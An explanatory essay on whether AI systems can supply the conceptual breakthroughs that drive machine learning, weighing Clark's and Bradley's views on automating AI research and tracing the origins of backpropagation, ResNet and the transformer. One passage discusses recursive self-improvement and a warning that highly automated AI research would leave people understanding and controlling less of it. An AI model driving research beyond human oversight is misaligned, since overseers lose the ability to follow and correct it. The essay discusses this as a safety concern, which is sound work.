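# Whether conceptual breakthroughs in machine learning still need human ingenuity, and how to test it

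## The claim and the argument behind it

In machine learning, programs acquire their abilities from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. For most of the field's history, people did all of the research, from thinking up methods and writing code to running experiments and interpreting the results. AI systems now do much of the coding and run a growing share of the experiments. Researchers disagree about whether AI can also supply the concepts that redirect the field. One view is that these still have to come from people, however much of the other work machines take on.

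### Basic terms

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The steps depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large network has billions of them. Training sets their values. A computer runs the network on some examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this with new examples from an enormous collection. Researchers call the measure of error the loss, and the rule for shifting the parameters the optimizer.

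A network's architecture consists of the operations it performs, their order, and the connections between its parts. Designers usually fix it before training begins. Two architectures can require very different amounts of computation to learn from the same data. A transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017, computes how relevant each word in a passage is to the others. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for any one input, so it can grow without a proportional increase in the computation needed to run it.

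A language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. It becomes a research agent when it is also able to write and run programs, read the results and choose a next step. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agents that propose ideas, run experiments and iterate on the open question of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it.

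"AI R&D automation" means the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. It applies the term to any use of AI that speeds up AI research, up to the point where AI systems drive the whole process. It also divides the work between the two main jobs at AI companies. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and assemble datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. In practice the jobs overlap. Most of the visible automation so far is in engineering, and the dispute is about automating the scientists' work.

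### Clark's essay and Bradley's reply

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and writes the newsletter Import AI. In May 2026 he published *Automating AI Research*, an essay arguing that AI systems will probably be able to build their own successors by the end of 2028. He concludes that AI research is mostly like building with Lego rather than like discovering general relativity (Clark, 2026).

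Clark describes a field in which researchers take a system that works well, scale up some part of it, such as the data or computation, fix what breaks, and then scale up again. Much of the remaining work is running known experiments with different settings, which software can also choose. Clark calls this "meat and potatoes" engineering. Occasionally someone has an idea that greatly reduces the resources needed, such as the transformer or the mixture-of-experts model. He thinks that AI systems "cannot yet invent radical new ideas", but that they may not need to, because uncreative systems could still improve themselves, though more slowly than creative ones.

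Clark had plenty of evidence for the engineering half. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code. The best score on its hardest tasks was about 21.5% in September 2024; in December 2025 one of its authors declared it solved, with a score of 95.5%. On an Anthropic test of how much a model can speed up the training code of a small language model, the average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The 52-times figure somewhat overstates the models' ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro and published in June 2026, warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is and does not carry over to real training runs. Agents did less well on PostTrainBench, where they try to improve small existing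 models through further training. They scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for the versions that human teams had produced.

Clark acknowledged that his evidence on invention was much thinner. Most of it came from mathematics. A team of mathematicians tried a Gemini model on around 700 of the open problems associated with Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they judged to be of some mild wider interest. He also mentioned Move 37, the move in AlphaGo's 2016 match that surprised expert Go players. Nobody had found a more impressive successor to it in ten years, which he counted as weak evidence against machine creativity. He did not expect full automation as early as 2027 because, he said, AI research contains "some requirement for creativity and heterodox insights". This is in slight tension with his claim that the technology may not need radical ideas. He seems to mean that creativity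 affects the speed of progress but not whether it happens, which would reconcile the two claims. But he added that if automation has not arrived by the end of 2028, the current approach has some fundamental deficiency and further progress will require human invention.

The AI researcher Herbie Bradley drew a more modest conclusion from the same evidence. He expects models to take over much of the work of junior research scientists, but not "research taste and creativity" or building a long-term research agenda, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. LessWrong's *Research Taste* describes taste, in roughly this sense, as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry".

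Bradley supported the claim by treating AI research as a search through possible methods. Creative insight is a very powerful shortcut through this huge space, even if enough computation might eventually turn up the good methods without it. Systems that lack such insight would speed up research modestly and leave the hard choices to people. He did allow for one kind of machine originality. A language model has read more fields than any person can, so it may find connections between distant literatures that human specialists miss. He expected this to help most in the mathematical parts of AI research, such as optimizer design, and least in work on data quality, which depends heavily on taste.

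Clark was very confident about engineering but conceded in his answer that his evidence on paradigm-shifting insight was thin. He still maintained the smaller point that even if research ability never improves, firms that automate their engineering will move faster with fewer people.

### The two premises

Behind the view that people remain indispensable lies a short argument.

- **Premise 1.** Further progress in machine learning needs conceptual breakthroughs, that is, new ideas that change which methods or problems the field works on, as opposed to better-tuned versions of known methods.
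- **Premise 2.** AI systems cannot supply conceptual breakthroughs without human ideas.
- **Conclusion.** Human ingenuity remains necessary for further progress.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise. Bradley defends something close to Premise 2, at least for the current kind of model. He accepts only a weaker form of Premise 1, since he grants that research would still speed up somewhat without machine creativity. Clark doubts Premise 1 and is undecided about Premise 2.

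*When AI builds itself* makes the fullest case against Premise 1. Anthropic concedes there that choosing which problems to work on may be the work that matters most, and that today's training methods may never produce that ability. But Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting "eureka" moments come years apart, and that in between the field advances by scaling systems up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well. This is a plausible account of how researchers spend their days, but it doesn't show that the later progress could have happened without the rare ideas. Years of incremental work on transformers were possible because somebody had first thought of the transformer, and that work might stop producing progress without a successor.

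Favaro and Clark challenge Premise 2 by suggesting that taste may be another ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. They report that Anthropic staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the human's suggestion was better. The best model of November 2025 was judged better 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 was judged better 64% of the time.

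The sample favours the models because it consists of moments where the human is known to have gone wrong. On 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Even a win on a fair sample would only show skill at choosing the next step in an investigation someone else had begun, which is much less than coming up with a new concept. Still, the improvement within five months is evidence that the models' judgement of this modest kind is not fixed.

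An experiment by the company Prime Intellect points the other way. Its agents searched for better optimizers for a small language model, made about 10,000 runs and beat the human record. They were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but by Prime Intellect's account they had trouble producing new ideas and needed new human records to build on. Clark, who covered the experiment in his newsletter, called it an open question how long this limitation will last. In *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, he describes a similar division of labour at Anthropic, where he works. One researcher ran a team of nine agents, setting some of the initial directions while the agents did the research.

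### What depends on the answer

If both premises hold, automated engineering makes research faster, but the process cannot sustain itself because it repeatedly has to wait for people. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, under which the part of a job that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. If a fraction *f* of research time goes into work that only people can do, and machines reduce the time for everything else to zero, research runs at most 1/*f* times as fast as before. The limit is a twentyfold gain if *f* is 5% and a twofold gain if it is 50%.

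Favaro and Clark estimate that setting research directions is a single-digit percentage of the work, and infer that acceleration would compound even if Claude never acquires good taste. The arithmetic supports a large gain, but it supports a compounding one only if the human share of the work keeps shrinking. Premise 2 implies that part of that share will not shrink.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the condition for a loop that does sustain itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. In their baseline model this happens when

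*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Each letter stands for an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Algorithmic efficiency means how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of performance.

- *a* is the direct effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the rate at which researchers improve it further. It is low if good ideas get harder to find.
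- *b* is the effect of AI capability on that same rate of improvement.
- *c* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.

If the sum is above 1, each gain in efficiency speeds up further gains more than proportionally. If it is below 1, growth continues but slows.

A shortage of human ideas would lower *b*. With the invented values *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 1, the sum is 1.2 and the acceleration feeds itself. If better models increasingly just finish their experiments sooner and then sit idle until somebody proposes the next one, *b* might fall to 0.4, which would reduce the sum to 0.8, and the acceleration would die away. Cunningham and colleagues list this shortage as a possible bottleneck, alongside shortages of computation and data, and give a "lack of taste" in AI agents as the example.

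Their own rough calibration puts the present loop below the threshold. To reach it, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, with signs that the figure is rising. The estimate relies on gains reported by AI engineers, so it is weak evidence on whether ideas in particular are the constraint.

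Other models give more explosive results. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that AI software improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, which would allow full automation to overcome diminishing returns. That calculation assumes AI systems can do all of the research, and therefore that Premise 2 is false. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* is harder to reconcile with the two-premise argument. According to Clark's summary, automating just 17% of software and hardware research together is enough to cause explosive economic growth. A figure that low is possible only if more of the automated work can make up for the work that humans still do. Anyone who accepts both premises has to deny that this is true of ideas, and say that no number of extra experiments can replace a missing concept.

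The answer matters for safety as well as for speed. Toner and colleagues warn that if AI research were highly automated, people would understand and control less of it and would have less time to react to what it produced. They expect a manageable pace, with humans closely involved, if progress stays limited by tasks that only people can do.

They also found that new data might not resolve the disagreement between the two camps. People who expect fast progress can attribute an apparent barrier to poor software tools that somebody will soon fix, while people who expect slow progress can reply that the tasks automated so far were easy to specify and score, and that success on those predicts nothing about the rest. As of January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for proposing research ideas or setting research strategy, the abilities Premise 2 depends on.

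## What "conceptual breakthrough" and "necessary" mean

The two-premise argument depends heavily on what "conceptual breakthrough" and "necessary" mean. A strict reading of "conceptual breakthrough" makes Premise 1 hard to believe, because the field has advanced for years at a time without one. A loose reading weakens Premise 2, because it would include the small, previously untried improvements that research agents already find. "Necessary" can refer to what machines could ever do or only to what they do now.

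### Tuning, recombination and scale

Tuning, recombination and scaling also improve models, so they are easy to confuse with conceptual breakthroughs. Tuning means adjusting the settings of a known method, such as the number of layers in a network. Recombination means joining published components while using each one essentially as its paper describes it. Scaling means running a known method with more parameters, data or computation.

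Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, give a useful way to picture how scale differs from the rest. Working at Baidu, they trained models on larger and larger portions of data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each domain the error fell along a curve of the form

error = *α* × *m*^*β*

where *m* is the number of training examples and *β* is a negative number that sets how steeply the curve falls. More data moves a model along its curve. Better architectures and optimizers lowered the whole curve by reducing *α*, but as far as the team could tell they left *β* alone.

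Scaling, then, means moving along an existing curve. Tuning, recombination and new concepts can all lower the curve, and researchers have to examine the idea itself to tell which one did, because the curve's shape isn't enough. Some breakthroughs might not show up on the curve because they change what researchers want to measure. Hestness and colleagues recommended scaling partly because it was less risky than pursuing advances in architecture, which often depend on "unreliable epiphany".

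### Kuhn: a change in the problems

The standard account of how a science changes direction comes from Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, Kuhn thought researchers spend most of their time on "normal science", in which a shared paradigm supplies both the puzzles and the tools for solving them. The paradigm includes theories, instruments, values and, above all, model solutions that everyone learns from. Researchers don't try to test it, and they ignore awkward results or explain them away if they can. When enough troublesome results pile up, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and a rival may replace it. The new paradigm must solve most of the puzzles that caused the trouble, but it may not explain everything the old one did.

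*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a change of this kind in the late 1980s and 1990s. In expert systems, people had written specialists' knowledge as rules for a program to follow. With machine learning, the program extracted the rules from examples. Researchers now needed well-prepared data instead of articulate experts, and accurate prediction became the test of knowledge. But it became harder to see what a program had learned.

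Computer scientists often use Kuhn's term "paradigm shift" more loosely than he did. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of crowdsourcing research, lists prompting (giving instructions to one large trained model) as a paradigm shift. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) let researchers in language processing interpret the term for themselves, and their interpretations often differed from Kuhn's.

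The looser use suits Premise 1 better, because the premise depends only on Kuhn's idea of a change in puzzles and model solutions. Prompting changed what many people worked on, though it is hard to name a crisis that came before it. If a breakthrough had to follow a crisis and overthrow a whole paradigm, very little in recent machine learning would qualify, and Premise 1 would be false almost by definition.

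### Boden: three kinds of creativity

While Kuhn describes what happens to a field, Margaret Boden, who studied creativity in minds and machines, classified the ways of arriving at an idea. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to produce novel and valuable ideas, and distinguishes three forms.

Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. An example from machine learning is attaching a search component to a transformer so that the model can look up relevant text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) notes that this effectively raised the amount of text seen in training about tenfold in one such system.

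Exploratory creativity searches within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. The best explorations also reveal the limits of the space. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) explored transformer shapes by varying depth and width while holding the number of parameters fixed. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. Other researchers could therefore expect little gain from searching this part of the space.

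Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules that define the space, so people can have ideas they could not have had before. Boden's example is August Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring. The proposal makes no sense if all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, so Kekulé had to change that assumption. Moving from expert systems to machine learning meant dropping a comparable assumption, that a person must supply the system's rules.

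Most conceptual breakthroughs probably take this third form, which Schapiro and Black (2025) combine with Kuhn's revolutions in *Transformational Creativity in Science*. But a combination can also redirect a field, and Boden warns against looking down on combination and exploration, which account for most of what great scientists do. She also concedes that no sharp line separates exploring a space from transforming it, because even a trivial change of rule permits something new. Someone has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental. Researchers who have labelled the work of AI agents used a four-class scale, which at least leaves room for the middle cases.

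*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) makes a more hostile criticism, arguing that academics keep Boden's vocabulary because it lets them classify AI as "sophisticated search" and therefore as "not really creative". This is a fair warning about labels based on mechanism. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), for example, sorts methods by the kind of creativity their mechanism should favour, though it stresses that these assignments are tendencies, not guarantees. If everything a machine does counts as search, and search counts as exploration, no result could show a machine transforming anything. It is safer to judge the idea and its effect on the field, whatever process produced it.

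### Novelty, gain and influence

Even when we judge ideas by their effects, we can use three criteria, which often rank ideas differently. Novelty is how different an idea is from anything already published. Gain is how much it improves results in a fair comparison, for instance by raising accuracy or saving computation. Influence is how much it changes what other researchers do next.

Scaling laws show how widely the criteria can diverge. A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. Kaplan and colleagues fitted such equations to transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Given enough data, doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. This was a finding about models rather than a method for building them. They compared their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the properties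 of a gas without tracking its molecules, and said they had no solid theory of why the equations held.

It did lead to advice about how to spend a computing budget. The cost of training is roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. At a fixed budget, a larger model has to see less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best *N* grows as *C*^0.73 and the best *D* as *C*^0.27. With 100 times the computation, a developer should make the model about 29 times larger but use only about 3.5 times as much text.

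The paper was moderately novel. Hestness and colleagues had reported power laws in four domains two years earlier, and Kaplan and colleagues cite related findings dating back to 2001. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) had pointed out that earlier studies showed such laws existed but gave no way to predict how a particular model would perform.

Its influence was enormous, as developers built larger and larger models while keeping the amount of training text almost constant. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, and all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens. It is much harder to claim a direct gain, because the advice was wrong.

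Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to check it. In one of their three methods, they trained models of various sizes with each of nine fixed amounts of computation and found the size with the lowest loss for each amount. All three methods implied that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, roughly as *C*^0.5, so 100 times the computation should go to a model 10 times larger, trained on 10 times as much text. They then trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and took less computation to run.

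Chinchilla's correction was only modestly novel. It revisited a question that Kaplan and colleagues had already asked and changed the value of an exponent, which is close to tuning. Yet it brought a larger immediate gain than the paper it corrected. It would still be odd to call Chinchilla the conceptual breakthrough of the two, because its correction depended on the earlier paper, which had made the allocation of computation something researchers could measure on small models and extrapolate.

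### A method that worked for disputed reasons

Batch normalisation is a method whose gain was obvious from the start. During training, the numbers that reach each layer of a network keep shifting, because the layers before it are still learning. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, standardised them. For each number *x* that a layer computes, their method takes the average and standard deviation over the current small batch of examples and produces

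*y* = *g* × (*x* − average) / (standard deviation) + *h*

The network learns *g* and *h* along with its other parameters, so it can restore the original scale if that works better. The method let a leading image classifier reach the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

Much of this was old. Researchers had long known that networks learn faster from standardised inputs, and several had tried to standardise the inner layers as well. But if the standardising happened outside the learning rule, it could cancel the effect of the rule's updates, and a parameter could grow without limit while the loss stayed the same. Ioffe and Szegedy's new step was to make standardising part of the network, so that the learning rule took account of it.

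They attributed its success to reducing "internal covariate shift", their name for the shifting inputs. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this by putting the instability back, adding random noise after the normalisation step and changing the noise's average and spread at every training step. The noisy networks trained almost as well as networks with ordinary batch normalisation and much better than networks without it. Direct measurements also showed that batch normalisation often failed to reduce the shift and sometimes increased it.

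Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change, which allows larger steps. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) agreed that nobody had rigorously established the original explanation, and explored another: that the method separates the length of a parameter vector from its direction. By then most deep learning models used batch normalisation by default.

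So a correct explanation can't be a condition for a breakthrough, or at least not one that applies only to machines. A system that found batch normalisation by trial and error and gave a poor account of why it worked would have done about as well as its inventors. The method itself is best treated as a borderline case of a conceptual breakthrough. It changed how almost everyone trained networks and prompted a search for alternatives, but the field went on working on much the same problems.

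### Four senses of "necessary"

People who say that human ingenuity is necessary may be making any of four claims, and different evidence would refute each.

| Sense | Claim | A single observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | No machine of any design could form a conceptual breakthrough. | A machine of any design, at any cost, forms one without a person supplying the idea. |
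| Beyond present systems | Language models and the agents built on them cannot do it, though other machines might. | One of these agents forms a breakthrough that was absent from its training data and instructions. |
| Better or cheaper from people | Machines can do it, but people do it better or for less money. | In a fair contest on the same open problems with the same budget, agents working alone match or beat human teams. |
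| Still done by people | Machines may be able to do it, but in practice the ideas come from people. | Dated records trace a breakthrough that the field has adopted to a machine. |

Boden calls an idea psychologically new if it is new to whoever had it, and historically new if nobody had it before. The first two claims are about ability, so a psychologically new idea is enough to refute them. For example, a machine could refute them by reaching a known breakthrough without any access to it. The claim about current practice is about the field's history, so only a historically new idea can refute it.

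Boden rejects the claim that computers can't produce creative work even in principle, because human creativity isn't magic. She sets aside a different claim, that a computer could never "really" be creative however well it performed. No observation could refute that claim, and it doesn't affect whether progress needs people.

The claim about present systems has more serious support. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent may write itself new tools, but that these come from a probabilistic model of human language and so cannot depart from what exists in the way transformation requires. This conclusion seems hasty, because a model of language can produce sentences nobody has written, and Kekulé could state his proposal in words chemists already had. The van der Schaar Lab's *Creativity in Machine Learning* makes the more careful claim that current models recombine and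 explore well but struggle to revise the problem itself without further capabilities.

*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) presents a system meant to supply one such capability. The system lets a language model change some of a problem's rules while preserving the task's requirements. This is a limited kind of transformation, since the task stays fixed. The example also shows why anyone defending the claim should say in advance what counts as a present system. Otherwise they can attribute any success to a new kind of machine.

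Even a clear success might not end the argument. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary on whether language models can make scientific discoveries, observes that "novel" and "useful" are fuzzy in practice and that it will be hard to work out afterwards how much credit a model deserves. The observations in the table can settle something only if both sides agree beforehand on what a breakthrough is and how to record where it came from. The contest could also end undecided, because breakthroughs are so rare that a small set of problems might produce none from either side.

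Premise 2 is about what AI systems can do, and Bradley's version covers only present ones. If he is right, people will remain necessary until somebody builds a different kind of system, which might happen soon. Evidence about current practice supports a much weaker conclusion. For example, the Anthropic researcher set directions for nine agents, but that doesn't show that the agents would have failed to set their own.

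### Four parts of ingenuity

"Ingenuity" also covers several abilities, and a system might have some of them without the others. Research involves choosing a problem, forming ideas, selecting which ones to pursue, and interpreting the results. "Research taste" covers most of these but leaves out forming ideas. Anthropic's test of whether Claude could suggest a better next step than a researcher mainly tested selection, within a problem a person had already chosen.

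In Kuhn's normal science the paradigm supplies the problems, so choosing one takes relatively little originality. It takes more when a field may be heading the wrong way because, according to Kuhn, there are no rules for deciding how much an unsolved puzzle matters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose well when they reopened a question about model size that other developers were treating as settled. Forming an idea is a separate achievement from choosing a problem. Many people had seen the value of standardising the inner layers of a network before Ioffe and Szegedy thought of a way to make it work.

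Boden thought the hard part for computers was selecting good ideas. A program can combine stored concepts "until kingdom come", she wrote, but most of the combinations will be worthless, and discarding those takes a wide knowledge of the world. She was writing in 2009, before language models absorbed much of that knowledge, so her reason is much weaker now. Cost still makes selection difficult. Hoffmann and colleagues note that developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they have to choose among ideas using small experiments. Scaling laws make this easier when small experiments reliably predict how an idea will work in a large model.

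Kaplan and colleagues' experiments were not, and the reason shows how hard it can be to interpret a result. They left embeddings, the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, out of their parameter counts because the curves looked cleaner without them. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that this choice and the small size of the models together account for much of the error. They trained five tiny models and got an exponent for model size of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

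Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the advice but partly misdiagnosed the mistake, which they attributed to how Kaplan and colleagues had scheduled the size of training steps. Pearce and Song's experiments contradict that explanation, as do those in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). Porian and colleagues traced the gap to the last layer's computation, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and settings that needed adjusting for models of different sizes. After correcting for these factors, they too arrived at Hoffmann and colleagues' law.

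In the original paper, Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their equations contradicted each other for models of around a trillion parameters. Their recipe added text so slowly that the predicted loss fell below what that much text should allow. They thought the laws most likely broke down by that point, and speculated that a model of that size might have extracted all the reliable information in language. The contradiction was also a reason to doubt the recipe, but they kept it.

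## Where the main ideas of deep learning came from

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Most of its central ideas have a long history, and the famous paper on an idea is rarely the first to contain it. We examine six cases that cover much of what today's systems depend on. For each, we ask which parts already existed, what was new, what prompted the work, who else reached the idea independently (without knowing of the others' work), and how long the field took to recognise it. We count an idea as recognised when a large part of the field starts using or extending it.

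### Backpropagation

Training a network requires calculating how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. Backpropagation calculates all of these changes in one backward pass through the network. The obvious alternative is to nudge one parameter at a time, run the network again and compare the loss, but with a billion parameters that takes a billion extra runs for a single training step.

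A network with two parameters, *v* = 2 and *w* = 3, computes *h* = *v* × *x*, then *y* = *w* × *h*, and its loss is (*y* − target)². If *x* is 1 and the target is 5, then *h* is 2, *y* is 6 and the loss is 1. The backward pass starts from the loss, which is rising 2 times as fast as *y*. Since *y* rises 2 times as fast as *w*, the loss rises 2 × 2 = 4 times as fast as *w*. Since *y* rises 3 times as fast as *h*, and *h* exactly as fast as *v*, the loss rises 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 times as fast as *v*. Both parameters should therefore be lowered to reduce the loss. The two calculations share their first factor, and in a deep network, reusing shared factors saves nearly all the computation that separate calculations would need. The backward pass takes only about twice as much computation as the forward pass. This explains the 6 in the formula for training compute, *C* = 6 × *N* × *D*, since the forward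 pass uses two operations per parameter per token and the backward pass uses four.

Backpropagation relies on the chain rule, which dates from the seventeenth century. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the efficient backward procedure for applying it in his 1970 master's thesis. He was studying how rounding errors build up in a long calculation, not neural networks. Paul Werbos worked out a version and used it on forecasting models in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, and later explained how to apply it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published versions in 1985.

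In 1986, sixteen years after Linnainmaa's thesis, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their version of backpropagation in *Nature*, and it was the one that caught on. Researchers had long known that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights could not learn some simple functions, but they lacked a good way to train inner layers. Rumelhart and his colleagues also showed what training those layers could do. They trained a network on facts about who was related to whom in two invented families, and its inner units came to represent a person's generation and nationality, though nobody had programmed it to represent either.

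### Convolutional networks on graphics processors

A convolutional network detects patterns by sliding small filters across an image. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels has nine weights, and the network uses the same nine everywhere, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere in the image. Connecting every pixel of a 224-by-224 image to every unit of an equally large layer would take about 2.5 billion weights.

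Kunihiko Fukushima built a network of this shape in 1980, and LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. For the next twenty years, large networks of this kind were too slow to train. Graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games, do thousands of simple calculations at once, and convolution consists of many simple calculations that can be done at the same time. A Microsoft team ran convolutional networks on a GPU in 2006. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland wrote much faster code, and in 2011 their networks won a contest in recognising traffic signs, making fewer mistakes than human volunteers.

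AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, followed in 2012. It competed in ImageNet, a contest with 1.2 million labelled training photographs. The network had 60 million parameters and trained for about a week on two gaming GPUs. Its units computed max(0, *x*), a function researchers had known for decades and mostly ignored. The team also used dropout, a recent technique from Hinton's group that switches off random units during training. AlexNet's five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Within about two years, almost every serious entrant was using convolutional networks.

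AlexNet was almost entirely a recombination of existing ideas at a larger scale. It belongs here because it persuaded computer vision researchers to stop designing features by hand. Cireşan's results combining convolution with GPUs were only about a year old at the time, but trained convolutional networks had existed for 23 years.

### Residual connections

In 2015 researchers found that adding layers beyond a certain point made networks worse, even on the images they had trained on. This was odd, because a deep network could always match a shallower one by having its extra layers pass their input through unchanged. Training evidently failed to find that solution. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, made it easy to find. If a group of layers computes *F*(*x*), the output becomes

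*y* = *x* + *F*(*x*)

The layers learn only the change to make to their input, and they can pass it through unchanged by outputting zero. The same addition helps backpropagation. In an ordinary network, every layer multiplies the backward signal. If each layer multiplies it by 0.8, about one seventy-thousandth remains after 50 layers. Residual connections always provide a route back that multiplies the signal by 1.

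The team trained networks of up to 152 layers, eight times as deep as a leading earlier design. An ensemble of these networks cut the ImageNet error to 3.57%.

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had used addition for the same purpose in 1997. Their long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes a sequence one item at a time and adds new information to a memory cell instead of overwriting it, so that signals persist over many steps. In spring 2015 Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber applied this idea to layers instead of time steps in their highway networks, where learned gates control how much of the input each layer passes through and how much it transforms. ResNet, as the 2015 design is known, has no such gates. Its inventors described highway networks as concurrent work and cited them again in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016). The field adopted ResNet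 within months. On a stricter view, additive connections had been available since 1997, and it took 18 years for researchers to use them in feedforward networks.

### From attention to the transformer

The transformer is the usual example of a breakthrough that only people could have had, so its origins deserve a closer look.

In 2014, neural translation systems consisted of two recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and update a running summary as they go. The encoder read the source sentence, and the decoder wrote the translation from the encoder's summary. Sutskever and colleagues had shown that such a system, built from LSTMs, could come close to the best conventional translation software. But the summary was the same size whether the sentence had five words or fifty, so long sentences were translated less well.

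In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed the need to compress the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector. Their decoder could use the encoder's states for all the source words. Before producing each new word, it gave every source word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and took the weighted average of the states, a method called attention. Alex Graves had used something similar in 2013 to generate handwriting. Within two months of Bahdanau's paper, Graves and colleagues at DeepMind published the neural Turing machine, which reads from a memory in much the same way.

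For the next few years, according to *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers mostly modified the mechanism or applied it to new tasks. Some let the words of one sentence attend to each other, which is called self-attention. Several papers used it in 2016 and early 2017 for reading comprehension, summarisation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Nearly all of them kept the recurrent network. Jakob Uszkoreit of Google co-wrote one exception in 2016.

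#### How it works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence altogether. In their transformer, every word produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a word, the network compares its query with every word's key, turns the comparisons into weights and averages the values:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

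*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables holding the queries, keys and values of all the words, and *d* is the length of a key. *QK*ᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is calculated by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results. Softmax makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1.

Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, used the example of "bank" in "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". Suppose each key has four numbers, and the query for "bank" scores 4 against "river" and 0 against two other words. Dividing the scores by √4 gives 2, 0 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The new representation of "bank" consists mostly of information from "river". A recurrent network would have to carry "bank" through every word between it and "river".

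The real model runs eight of these comparisons in parallel, each with its own learned queries, keys and values, because a single average would blur different relationships together. It also adds a pattern of sine waves to each word to mark its position, since attention by itself ignores word order.

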